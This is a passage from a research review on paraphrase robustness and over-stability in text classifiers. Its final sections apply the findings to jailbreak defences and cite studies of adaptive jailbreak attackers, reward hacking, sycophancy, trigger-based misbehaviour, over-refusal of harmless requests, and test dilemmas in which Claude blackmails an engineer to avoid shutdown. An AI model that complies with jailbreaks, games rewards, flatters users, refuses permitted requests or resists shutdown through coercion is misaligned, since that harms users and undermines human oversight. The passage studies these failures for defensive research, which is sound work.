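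Bespalov and colleagues rewrote only toxic tweets, so a model could learn to treat lookalike characters and strange misspellings as signs of toxicity. It would then resist ToxicTrap without understanding the text any better. Making the same edits to benign tweets would show whether this had happened. Some of the attack's rewrites also have doubtful labels, such as one that replaced a swear word with "lousy" but still counted as offensive.

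### Imitating human attacks

Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, tried to cover the changes people make. They used ANLI, an inference dataset that crowdworkers wrote in three rounds. In each round, workers read a passage and wrote a statement about it that a model would misjudge. Sinha and colleagues trained a BERT model on the 16,900 examples from the first round and kept the later rounds for testing.

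They then fine-tuned T5, a text-generating model, to write a new statement in the style of the first round, given a passage and the desired label. A second version, ICE, also has a small classifier that steers each word towards the desired label. ICE often recombines existing examples. For instance, it combined a statement about the population of Nassau County with one about a resort called Crystal Mountain to produce "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016." The table shows accuracy after adding each kind of generated example to the human ones.

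| Added to the training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler's rewrites of round 1 | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Imitations | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| ICE | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Imitation helped against later human attacks, while word substitution mostly did harm. The gains look less impressive when compared with random guessing, which would get 33% with three possible labels. On a hate-speech dataset, ICE clearly helped within the round it imitated, but its gains on later rounds were about the size of the statistical error.

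Accuracy also depended on the kind of examples T5 imitated. When T5 learned from ordinary inference examples instead of human attacks, its plain imitations lowered accuracy on round 2 to 28.1%, and ICE raised it only to 33.7%. This supports the view that the training data must contain the right kinds of change.

Two other findings are harder to explain. TextFooler's rewrites were less useful than the plain imitations, even though they were closer to round 2 by an automatic measure of similarity between collections of text. The imitations also had worse labels. In samples of 100, Sinha and colleagues judged 39% of the imitations' labels to be correct, compared with 51% for TextFooler and 78% for ICE. Either coverage isn't enough to explain the results, or general similarity is a bad measure of it. The later rounds were also less different than they might seem, because the workers wrote them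 under the same procedure and nobody attacked the newly trained models.

### Rewriting the input before classifying it

Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to undo the rewording. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) trained a T5 model called ATINTER to turn TextFooler's rewrites back into the original texts. They also trained it on the partly altered texts that TextFooler produces along the way, and on unaltered texts, which it had to leave unchanged. In use, ATINTER processes every input before it reaches the classifier.

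The table shows the percentage of attacks that failed against a BERT classifier. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews. ATINTER was trained separately for each dataset, and all the training rewrites came from TextFooler.

| Attack | SST-2, without | SST-2, with ATINTER | AG News, without | AG News, with ATINTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 4.8% | 24.0% | 18.2% | 73.0% |
| PWWS | 13.4% | 22.9% | 43.2% | 63.9% |
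| TextBugger | 31.3% | 40.5% | 47.7% | 63.9% |
| DeepWordBug | 18.6% | 25.3% | 38.9% | 49.7% |
| BAE | 33.9% | 34.2% | 84.8% | 87.3% |

Accuracy on unaltered text fell by less than half a point. The small gains against BAE are consistent with both explanations, that the training rewrites lacked some kinds of changes and that the model learned the habits of their generator, because BAE takes its replacements from BERT instead of from word vectors. The gains against DeepWordBug are more surprising, since it only misspells words and TextFooler never does. T5 may have learned to correct spelling during pretraining. Larger versions of T5 also rewrote text better, so some of the protection probably comes from general knowledge of English and not from the training rewrites.

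Gupta and colleagues then used the film-review version of ATINTER on other tasks. Against TextFooler, it raised the share of failed attacks on AG News from 18.2% to 30.8%, less than a quarter of the gain from a rewriter trained on news. On MNLI, an inference dataset, the share rose only from 1.1% to 2.8%. Some of the ability to undo substitutions therefore carries over to new labels, as with Zhou and colleagues' image generator, but most of the benefit was specific to the kind of text ATINTER was trained on.

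### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of these studies varied the kind of rewording independently of its source. A researcher could do this by having both a language model and a group of people reword the same voice-assistant requests, once by moving a phrase to the front and once by replacing words with synonyms. A classifier would then train on the original requests and, for half of the intents, the language model's versions with a moved phrase. Testing it on new requests from each combination of source and rewording would give a different result under each explanation.

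| Explanation | Expected change in flip rate |
|---|---|
| Missing changes | Falls on moved phrases from both sources, but not on synonyms |
| Generator's habits | Falls on both kinds of rewrite from the language model, but not on people's |
| Conflict | Rises on synonyms |
| Labels with few rewrites | Falls only for the intents that had rewrites in training |

People would need to check that every test rewrite kept the original intent. The researcher could also train another classifier on both kinds of change, with as many examples of each as a specialised classifier gets, to measure how much any conflict between them hurts performance.

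## When a model becomes too insensitive to changes in meaning

"Flights from Boston to Denver" and "flights from Denver to Boston" contain the same words but ask for different flights. A model that returns the same flights for both is over-stable, meaning it keeps its answer after an edit that should change the answer. A test that contains only paraphrases can't detect this fault, because the correct answer never changes.

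Models can be too insensitive to changes in meaning even when they haven't been trained to give the same answer to paraphrases. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) fine-tuned BERT on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a set of about 400,000 question pairs labelled as duplicates or not. BERT classified over 90% of ordinary QQP pairs correctly, but only 33% of pairs with nearly the same words in a different order, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" Labelling every such pair a duplicate would have been correct about 31% of the time.

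Only about 1,000 QQP pairs have exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. A model can therefore use shared words to predict shared meaning with almost no increase in training error. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 human-labeled pairs with reordered words to the training data, BERT's accuracy on such pairs rose to 85%.

### How faulty rewrites teach over-stability

Invariance training can make a model even less sensitive to changes in meaning if some of the rewrites change the correct answer. When each rewrite is given the original text's label, systematic rewriting mistakes teach the model wrong answers, while random ones mainly make it less confident.

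When the mistakes are random, a consistency loss does more damage than label copying. Suppose a generator reverses the route in a random fifth of its rewrites, for example by turning "flights from Boston to Denver" into "flights to Boston from Denver". Suppose also that each request has one rewrite, both directions are equally common, and the model gives the correct route the same probability a on every text. One text in ten then has a wrong label, and the label loss is lowest at a = 0.9. The consistency loss is zero for a valid pair, but for a pair with a reversed route it is

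KL = (2a − 1) ln[a / (1 − a)].

This is 1.76 at a = 0.9 and 4.50 at a = 0.99, so the loss penalises the model more as it becomes more certain of the right answers. It is zero only at a = 0.5, where the model can't tell the two directions apart. Adding the consistency loss with weight λ lowers the value of a that training aims for:

| λ | Best value of a |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.64 |
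| 10 | 0.58 |

The model still scores the correct route higher, but by a shrinking margin. Unlabelled text has no label loss to counteract this, so the model minimises its loss by ignoring the direction of travel completely.

### Distance and meaning

Researchers often try to exclude faulty rewrites by limiting how far a rewrite can be from the original. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain why such a limit can fail whatever its value. If distance is the number of changed words, reversing the cities in a request to travel from Boston to Denver changes only two words, while "I need to get to Denver and I'm leaving from Boston" changes many more and keeps the route. Any limit loose enough to allow this paraphrase would also allow the reversal, which has a different correct answer.

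If ε is below ε*, training doesn't cover the long paraphrase, so the model may get it wrong. If ε is large enough to include the paraphrase, the permitted range also includes the reversed route, and a model that gives the same answer throughout that range must get the reversed route wrong.

A distance measure avoids this problem only if every text with the same answer is closer to the original than every text with a different answer. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as solving the task, because anyone could then use it to classify a new text by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. This result applies to any measure, including the similarity scores that researchers use to filter paraphrases. It doesn't apply to training on paraphrases that people have checked, because human judgement replaces the distance limit.

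The experiments, by contrast, are specific to images. Tramèr and colleagues altered pictures of handwritten digits, changing each pixel by no more than a fixed amount, and asked people which digits they now saw. They tested a model that was mathematically guaranteed to keep the original label on at least 87% of the standard test pictures under any change within this limit. On 100 automatically altered pictures, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 pictures altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it also applied to some altered pictures for which the original label was no longer right.

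When people read an altered picture as a new digit, an ordinary model gave the same answer 51% of the time, while five models designed to resist pixel changes did so 8% to 27% of the time. Text has no equivalent of a small change to every pixel, so these figures don't predict how large the effect would be for paraphrases.

### Synonyms and antonyms

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, looked for the same trade-off in text. Their synonym attack could replace any number of words and succeeded if the model's answer changed. Their antonym attack could replace only one word and succeeded if the answer stayed the same. They used QQP and MNLI (the dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another) because replacing one word with its antonym often changes the relationship between two sentences.

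The table shows how often each attack succeeded against BERT, so lower numbers are better. A2T is Yoo and Qi's adversarial training method. SAFER trains on randomly chosen synonyms without checking whether they cause errors.

| Training | MNLI, synonyms | MNLI, antonyms | QQP, synonyms | QQP, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
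| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |

SAFER gave the most protection against synonym attacks, but it made BERT more over-stable on both datasets. For RoBERTa on MNLI, it raised the antonym attack's success rate from 55.9% to 67.2%. A2T, by contrast, made BERT less vulnerable to antonym attacks, especially on QQP, and made RoBERTa only one or two points more vulnerable. The evidence for a trade-off therefore comes mainly from SAFER.

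One possible reason is that SAFER treated words with similar vectors as synonyms. Opposites such as "increase" and "decrease" often have similar vectors because they appear in similar contexts, so some of the "synonyms" may have reversed a sentence's meaning.

The antonym figures probably overstate over-stability, because some replacements don't change the correct answer. For example, "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" still supports the conclusion that "we should have some outdoor activities" when "great" is replaced with "bad". The effect also depends on the edit. When Chen and colleagues added or removed a negation instead, SAFER made BERT more over-stable on QQP but had no significant effect on MNLI.

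Contrast sets provide better evidence. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) introduced them in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts create them by making small edits to test examples, usually so that the correct answer changes, without looking at any model's output. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *CLINE*, used contrast sets to test FreeLB, the method that trains on perturbed word vectors. On film reviews, FreeLB raised BERT's accuracy on TextFooler's rewrites from 88.7% to 91.9% but lowered it on the contrast set from 89.8% to 87.7%. On SNLI, BERT's accuracy rose from 48.6% to 56.1% on the rewrites and fell from 73.0% to 71.4% on the contrast set. With FreeLB, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by only about half a point on each contrast set, which could be noise.

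These experiments used word substitutions and perturbed vectors. The closest result for full paraphrases comes from Artetxe and colleagues, who found that training RoBERTa on back-translations made it much less accurate on examples about antonyms. The model may have become over-stable, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether it was ignoring the antonyms.

### Contrastive losses

A contrastive loss trains a model on both kinds of edit at once. Chen and colleagues' better-performing version works as follows:

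1. For each training text, a program writes a positive example by substituting synonyms and a negative example by substituting antonyms.
2. The network computes a vector for each of the three texts.
3. The program measures the distance d₊ from the original to the positive example and the distance d₋ from the original to the negative one.
4. It adds λ · max(0, d₊ − d₋ + m) to the usual label loss and updates the model.

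Suppose the margin m is 0.5. If the positive example is 0.3 away from the original text and the negative one is 0.1 away, the contrastive loss is 0.7. Training pulls the positive example closer and pushes the negative one away until the negative one is at least 0.5 farther from the original than the positive one. Collapse, in which the model gives every text the same vector, minimises a plain consistency loss but leaves the contrastive loss at 0.5, because both distances are zero.

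With this loss, the antonym attack's success rate against BERT fell from 57.5% to 34.3% on MNLI and from 44.9% to 16.2% on QQP. The synonym attack's success rate also fell, to 25.7% and 15.7%, but SAFER gave much more protection. Accuracy on the original examples hardly changed. However, the training edits came from the same synonym and antonym lists as the attacks, so the results don't show whether the model would detect other changes in meaning, such as two cities being reversed.

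Wang, Ding and colleagues' method, also called CLINE, had a harder test. They trained RoBERTa further on books and Wikipedia, replacing about 40% of the words in each positive example with synonyms and related words, and about 20% of those in each negative example with antonyms or random words. If h, h₊ and h₋ are the vectors of the original, positive and negative texts, the contrastive loss is

−log [ exp(h · h₊) / (exp(h · h₊) + exp(h · h₋)) ],

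which falls as the original's vector becomes more similar to the positive example's than to the negative one's. They combined it with two losses for predicting hidden words and detecting replaced ones. They then fine-tuned the model on each task and measured contrast consistency, the share of cases in which it answered both the original and the edited versions correctly.

| Task | RoBERTa | CLINE |
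|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 87.1% | 88.5% |
| Whether a statement supports a claim | 65.0% | 72.2% |
| Yes/no questions | 43.9% | 47.8% |
| SNLI | 67.8% | 69.2% |

The gains are modest, but they come from tests on edits that people wrote. Accuracy on TextFooler's rewrites also rose slightly on all four datasets tested. Wang, Ding and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the best result on the contrast sets, so both models' scores are probably a little too high.

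A similar penalty can act on a model's output instead of its vectors. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, trained a technical-support chatbot with

max(0, M + log P(t | x₋) − log P(t | x)),

where t is the correct reply to message x, x₋ is the message after a meaning-changing edit, and M is a margin. The penalty makes the old reply less likely after the edit, so nobody has to write a new one. After training on negated messages, the chatbot's replies to such messages matched the old replies less closely, as they should, and its replies to ordinary messages did not get worse. But a different reply isn't necessarily a correct one.

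### Mislabelled negative examples

If a supposed negative example is really a paraphrase, a contrastive loss pushes apart the representations of two texts that need the same answer. This can make the model give different answers to paraphrases again, which invariance training was supposed to prevent.

Zhang and colleagues' data shows how often this could happen with word swaps. Their program exchanged words or phrases of the same type, and five people judged each resulting pair. By majority vote, 33% of the pairs from Quora and 12% of those from Wikipedia were still paraphrases. These rates would have been higher if the program had not already discarded almost all swaps that only reordered a list, such as "A and B" and "B and A".

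The most useful negatives may also be the riskiest. In contrastive training on images, *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?* (2020) found that the 5% of negatives most similar to the original were necessary and sufficient for good results. But the very hardest of these hurt results, because too many belonged to the same class as the original. *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2020) found that it helps to account for this possibility when choosing negatives. Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who built a dataset write the edits themselves, and estimate that one person can write about 1,000 in roughly a week.

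### Questions that no longer have an answer

A program can sometimes change a question so that the new correct answer is predictable. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) replaced names, dates and similar details in questions about a passage. After these changes, the passage usually no longer contained an answer. They searched for altered questions to which BERT gave the same answer as before, with higher confidence. For example, BERT answered "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?" with "San Mateo" at 98% confidence. When they replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer", BERT gave the same answer at 99% confidence.

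With up to six replacements per question, the attack succeeded on 54.7% of the questions that BERT had answered, even though its training data included unanswerable questions. Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful attacks and judged that 84% of the altered questions were valid and needed a different response. They then retrained BERT with altered questions labelled "no answer", choosing the replacements either at random or with the attack.

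| Training | Attack success | Attack success, new names | F1, answerable questions | Accuracy, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.7% | 51.7% | 77.1 | 76.0% |
| Random replacements | 18.9% | 20.7% | 72.2 | 80.7% |
| Adversarial replacements | 28.3% | 23.8% | 76.4 | 77.1% |

Both methods also worked against names that had not appeared in the training edits. Random replacements also raised F1 from 66.0 to 70.3 on Jia and Liang's AddSent test, which adds distracting sentences to the passage. But they lowered F1 on answerable questions by almost five points. The overall score doesn't show this drop because the gain on unanswerable questions cancels it. A model that too readily predicts that questions are unanswerable may also reject unfamiliar wordings of answerable ones, but the main experiments didn't include paraphrases to test this.

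### A paired test

A claim of paraphrase robustness therefore needs a test with two rewrites of each example: a paraphrase x′ with the original answer y, and a meaning-changing edit x″ with a different answer y″. The score is the share of examples for which

f(x) = y, f(x′) = y and f(x″) = y″.

Both rewrites should change about the same number of words, so that a model can't tell them apart by counting changes. For the original request "flights from Boston to Denver", three simple rules would give these results:

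| Rule | "flights to Denver from Boston" | "flights to Boston from Denver" |
|---|---|---|
| The first city is the departure city | Wrong | Wrong |
| Any request with these two cities is for Boston to Denver | Right | Wrong |
| The departure city follows "from" | Right | Right |

A test with only the paraphrase would give the second and third rules the same perfect score.

A model can be too sensitive and over-stable at once. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found both problems in a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on QQP. When one question was active and the other passive, the model failed on 98.6% of pairs with the same meaning, such as "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" It also failed on every pair in which the passive question reversed who did what, such as "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?"

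Later language models have also been over-stable. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, programming problems with a crucial word reversed, such as "max" changed to "min". A program that solves the new problem should fail the original problem's tests, but only 54% of the models' programs did. This figure may overstate how often the models adapted, because it also counts broken programs. However, the original function name often remained in the prompt and could contradict the edited text. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced it with a neutral name, the share of programs that failed the original tests rose to 66%.

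*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tests models on two edited versions of each arithmetic problem, one that rewords the text and one that changes a single number. To evaluate paraphrase training, a researcher would run a test like this before and after training, with paraphrases from a generator not used in training and answers checked by people. If the flip rate falls but the model keeps its old answer on more of the meaning-changing edits, at least some of the apparent robustness is over-stability. Good results on both measures would still apply only to the kinds of edit tested. As Gardner and colleagues point out, a contrast set can reveal a model's mistakes but can't prove that there are no others.

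## The same pattern in safety training against jailbreaks

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak rewords such a request so that the model complies. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, call this a failure of invariance, because the harmful intent stays the same while the response changes.

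The work on paraphrases may therefore be a precedent for a common way of fixing jailbreaks. A developer finds a wording that defeats refusal training, adds examples of it to the training data, and measures success on the same kind of wording. Like any test whose examples are generated the same way as the training data, this can overstate how well the model handles other wordings. Several studies of defences have run into this problem, but a few defences have transferred to unfamiliar attacks better than most earlier classifiers did.

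### A classifier for injuries in stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried to build a system that continues a story without injuring any of the characters. One language model proposed the next sentence, and a classifier rejected it if it seemed to introduce an injury. The classifier was a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a model similar to BERT. After training it on 166,210 labelled story excerpts, they added examples from three attacks:

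1. Contractors wrote 1,492 excerpts, trying to include injuries that the classifier would miss.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these excerpts, and the researchers kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier accepted as harmless.
3. Contractors wrote 4,904 more excerpts with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

People labelled all the examples, including the paraphrases, and found injuries in 46% of the contractors' first set but only 21% of the paraphrases. Giving every paraphrase the label "injury" would therefore have introduced many errors. Keeping only the paraphrases that fooled the classifier probably raised the share that no longer described an injury.

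The table shows how long contractors took, on average, to find an injury that the classifier missed.

| Attack | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

These are mostly same-generator tests, because the final classifier had trained on examples of both kinds. But a classifier trained only on the first two rounds also took longer to fool with the tool than the original classifier, which suggests that training against one kind of attack gives some protection against another.

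Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary excerpts. Of the 2,447 injuries in a new test set, the classifier missed two before the training and two after it. The classifier had almost no room to improve, because the researchers had set it to reject anything with more than about a 0.2% probability of containing an injury. At that setting, it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless excerpts.

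Redwood Research's later assessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, is more pessimistic. A researcher using the tool needed only about 40 minutes to get the final classifier to accept a sentence describing an explicit, violent death. Redwood Research suspects much of the apparent gain came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of the contractors' examples. Many contractors had reused a few simple tactics, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples. More frequent updates might have forced the contractors to find new tactics, much as repeated adversarial training exposes new weaknesses in a model.

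### Ignoring a suggested answer

Language models often agree with a user who suggests a wrong answer, a fault known as sycophancy. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, tried to remove it from GPT-3.5 Turbo without using correct answers. The model first answered questions that contained no suggested answer, with step-by-step reasoning in half of the training examples. The researchers then added a suggestion favouring a random option to the questions and trained the model to give its original response anyway.

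They tested the model on new questions with the same kind of suggestion, and with eight other influences not used in training. The table gives the extra share of questions on which the model chose a particular wrong answer because the prompt favoured it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, it gives the share of answers that changed. The control model was trained on its own responses to ordinary questions without suggestions.

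| Influence on the answer | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of all eight untrained influences | 43% | 38% | 27% |

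The trained influence fell by 86% and the untrained ones by an average of 37%, compared with 12% for the control. The transfer was considerable but varied widely. Chua and colleagues suggest that the influence of option order was hard to correct because the prompt contained no particular text for the model to learn to ignore.

The training data included 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, placed at different points in the prompt. When the researchers used only one version, the untrained influences fell by 20% instead of 37%.

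But the model did not become more consistent when the question itself was in different words. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions, and the researchers checked that the correct answers stayed the same. They then measured the entropy of the model's answers to each question,

H = −Σ_k p(k) log₂ p(k),

where p(k) is the share of the wordings that led to answer k. If all ten wordings lead to the same answer, the entropy is 0. A nine-to-one split gives 0.47 bits, and an even split between two answers gives 1 bit. The average was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, the same as for the control. GPT-4 scored 0.76 bits, so lower entropy was possible. Learning to ignore added text therefore seems to be a different skill from recognising the same question in new words.

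The training may also have made the model slightly over-stable. On tasks that required it to repeat a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%.

### Consistency losses against jailbreaks

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to refusals. They paired plain harmful requests with jailbreak versions and kept only pairs for which the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model. They then trained each model to respond to the jailbreak as it had responded to the plain request.

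They compared this output loss with an activation loss, which is the average squared distance between the current model's internal vectors for the jailbreak and the original model's vectors for the plain request. They computed the activation loss only over the text that both prompts shared at the end, because using all positions made training unstable.

The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. The first two test sets contain jailbreaks, and the last two contain harmless requests that look harmful. "Older refusals" means ordinary fine-tuning on responses written by the previous version of Gemini.

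| Training | Jailbreaks that worked, ClearHarm | Jailbreaks that worked, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Older refusals | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Activation loss | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Output loss | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

The output loss stopped most jailbreaks, but the model also refused many more harmless requests. This is a form of over-stability, because the model keeps refusing even when a change in meaning has made the request acceptable. The two sets of harmless requests contain only 86 and 105 examples and don't represent ordinary use. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would reduce the problem.

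The test requests came from different datasets than the training requests, but the jailbreaks applied to them included both kinds used in training and new kinds. The published results don't separate the two, so they don't show how well the training works on a new kind of jailbreak.

Both losses reduced sycophancy by about the same amount but changed the network differently. In a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, training with the output loss moved the internal vectors for the paired prompts further apart. A model can therefore learn to give two prompts the same answer without representing them more similarly.

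These methods also depend on the model having good behaviour to copy. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* tested seven methods, including both of these losses, on models deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave. Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), but it usually made sycophantic models more sycophantic. The paper proposes that consistency training tends to strengthen bad behaviour that is stable across prompts and suppress behaviour that is easily disrupted.

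### Training on cases or on principles

Anthropic had a similar problem when testing its Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which a model could act unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer, to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. This lowered the misbehaviour rate on the test dilemmas only from 22% to 15%.

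The training worked much better when the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice. The best version reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and a larger dataset of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. The situations were similar in all these experiments, so most of the improvement came from the content of the responses.

Next, Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. These were much less like the test, where the AI itself had to act, but 3 million tokens of them improved the test score as much as the 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test had raised the test score without improving results on such audits.

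Unfamiliar situations explain at most part of the advice data's success. In a final step, Claude had also rewritten the responses to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, misbehaviour on the test dilemmas rose to 19%, almost as high as with no special training.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that two models can learn different values from identical fine-tuning examples if they are first trained on different documents about how they should behave.

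These experiments used ethical dilemmas, not jailbreaks, so they are only indirect evidence about refusal training. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one specific jailbreak. They object to it when the test cases represent a broader failure, because it may remove the symptom that would have revealed that failure.

### Attackers who adapt

A kind of rewording that training didn't cover does more damage when someone is looking for it. A voice assistant that fails on a sentence structure found in 1% of requests will fail on at most 1% of requests for that reason, but an attacker who discovers such a gap can use it every time.

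Han and colleagues measured how much more often jailbreaks succeed when the attacker adapts to the model. They trained three models on 100 harmful requests with jailbreak versions, then tested them on stored jailbreak versions of 100 other requests. They also trained a separate automated attacker against each model. Without any defence, the stored jailbreaks worked on 32% to 38% of the requests, depending on the model, while the adaptive attackers succeeded on an average of 97%.

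They compared two ways of training the models to respond to a jailbreak as they would to the plain request. The first used fixed responses, as Chua and colleagues had done. In the second, called on-policy training, the model writes a new response to the jailbreak at each step, while a frozen copy of the original model sees the plain request. For each token in the response, the program calculates

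log q(token) − log p(token),

where q is the current model's probability for that token and p is the frozen copy's. Averaged over the model's own responses, this gives the KL divergence of q from p. Training lowers it by discouraging responses that the frozen copy would be unlikely to give.

| Model | Stored jailbreaks, fixed responses | Stored jailbreaks, on-policy | Adaptive attacker, fixed responses | Adaptive attacker, on-policy |
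|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4% | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Both versions of Qwen3-4B scored perfectly on the stored jailbreaks, so that test did not reveal the difference between them. On the third model, gpt-oss-20b, the two methods were about equally robust, but training on fixed responses reduced accuracy on three general tests to single digits.

The on-policy results are encouraging because the model was trained on fixed jailbreaks but tested against attackers that could adapt. However, each attacker had only a limited number of training rounds, so a near-zero success rate doesn't rule out that a stronger attack would succeed.

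### Transfer to unfamiliar jailbreaks

The clearest evidence against a simple analogy comes from *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence that adjusts the strength of selected attention heads, which control how a network combines information from different words. *AttentionSwitch* trained separate versions of the defence on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and jailbreaks produced by automated search, then tested each version on a range of attacks.

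| Harmful examples in training | Attacks rejected | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Automatically generated jailbreaks only | 97.2% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.6% | 10.1% |

The first version rejected almost as many attacks as the version trained on all three kinds of example, although it had seen no jailbreaks in training. It should have done much worse if success depended on having seen each kind of rewording. One possible explanation is that the underlying model could already recognise harmful intent in many wordings, and the training only made it act on what it recognised. These results are averages, so the first version may still be weak against a particular attack.

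Training on more varied jailbreaks still helped another defence. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trained a model to work out an answer and then check whether it was safe. Training on a single collection of jailbreaks gave good protection, but adding other kinds made the model more resistant to methods that appeared in neither training set.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training against one kind of failure also affects others. Training with the output loss on jailbreaks also reduced sycophancy, and training one kind of internal vector to be consistent on sycophancy examples also reduced jailbreaks. But methods that acted on the network's internal values made a model more likely to produce distressed-sounding text after a user repeatedly rejected its answers.

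They also studied models that misbehaved when a particular instruction from their training reappeared. Training with the output loss on that instruction also reduced misbehaviour when the instruction was paraphrased. The effect therefore transferred to new wordings of the same trigger, while Chua and colleagues looked for transfer from suggested answers to paraphrased questions and found none.

### Requests with no single correct response

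Unlike a film review, which has one correct sentiment label, a harmful request has many acceptable responses. A model can refuse briefly, explain the danger, or offer safe information on the same subject. Requiring identical text would be too strict, so f(x) = f(x′) makes sense only if f indicates whether the response is safe.

This makes success harder to measure. Irpan and colleagues used a language model to judge the responses. In a sample chosen to include difficult cases, they agreed with 91% of its judgements of unsafe responses, but only 79% of its judgements of wrongly refused harmless requests. Some jailbreaks also change what the user is asking for, which may change the safest useful response.

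Safety training can also use data that the early classifiers lacked. A written refusal can explain which harm it is meant to prevent, while the label "negative" doesn't explain why a review is negative. Kutasov and colleagues got their best results from responses with such explanations. Copying a label onto more paraphrases adds no explanation, so its failures are weak evidence about training on explanations.

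The precedent applies most directly when a developer trains a model on examples of one jailbreak paired with short refusals, then tests it on more examples of that jailbreak. The model could pass because it has a general understanding of harmful requests or because it refuses anything that resembles the new examples. The results from *AttentionSwitch* make the first explanation more plausible for large pretrained models than it was for the classifiers of 2018. To distinguish the two, a developer would need to leave whole families of jailbreaks out of training, let attackers adapt to the finished model, and test it on harmless requests with similar wording.
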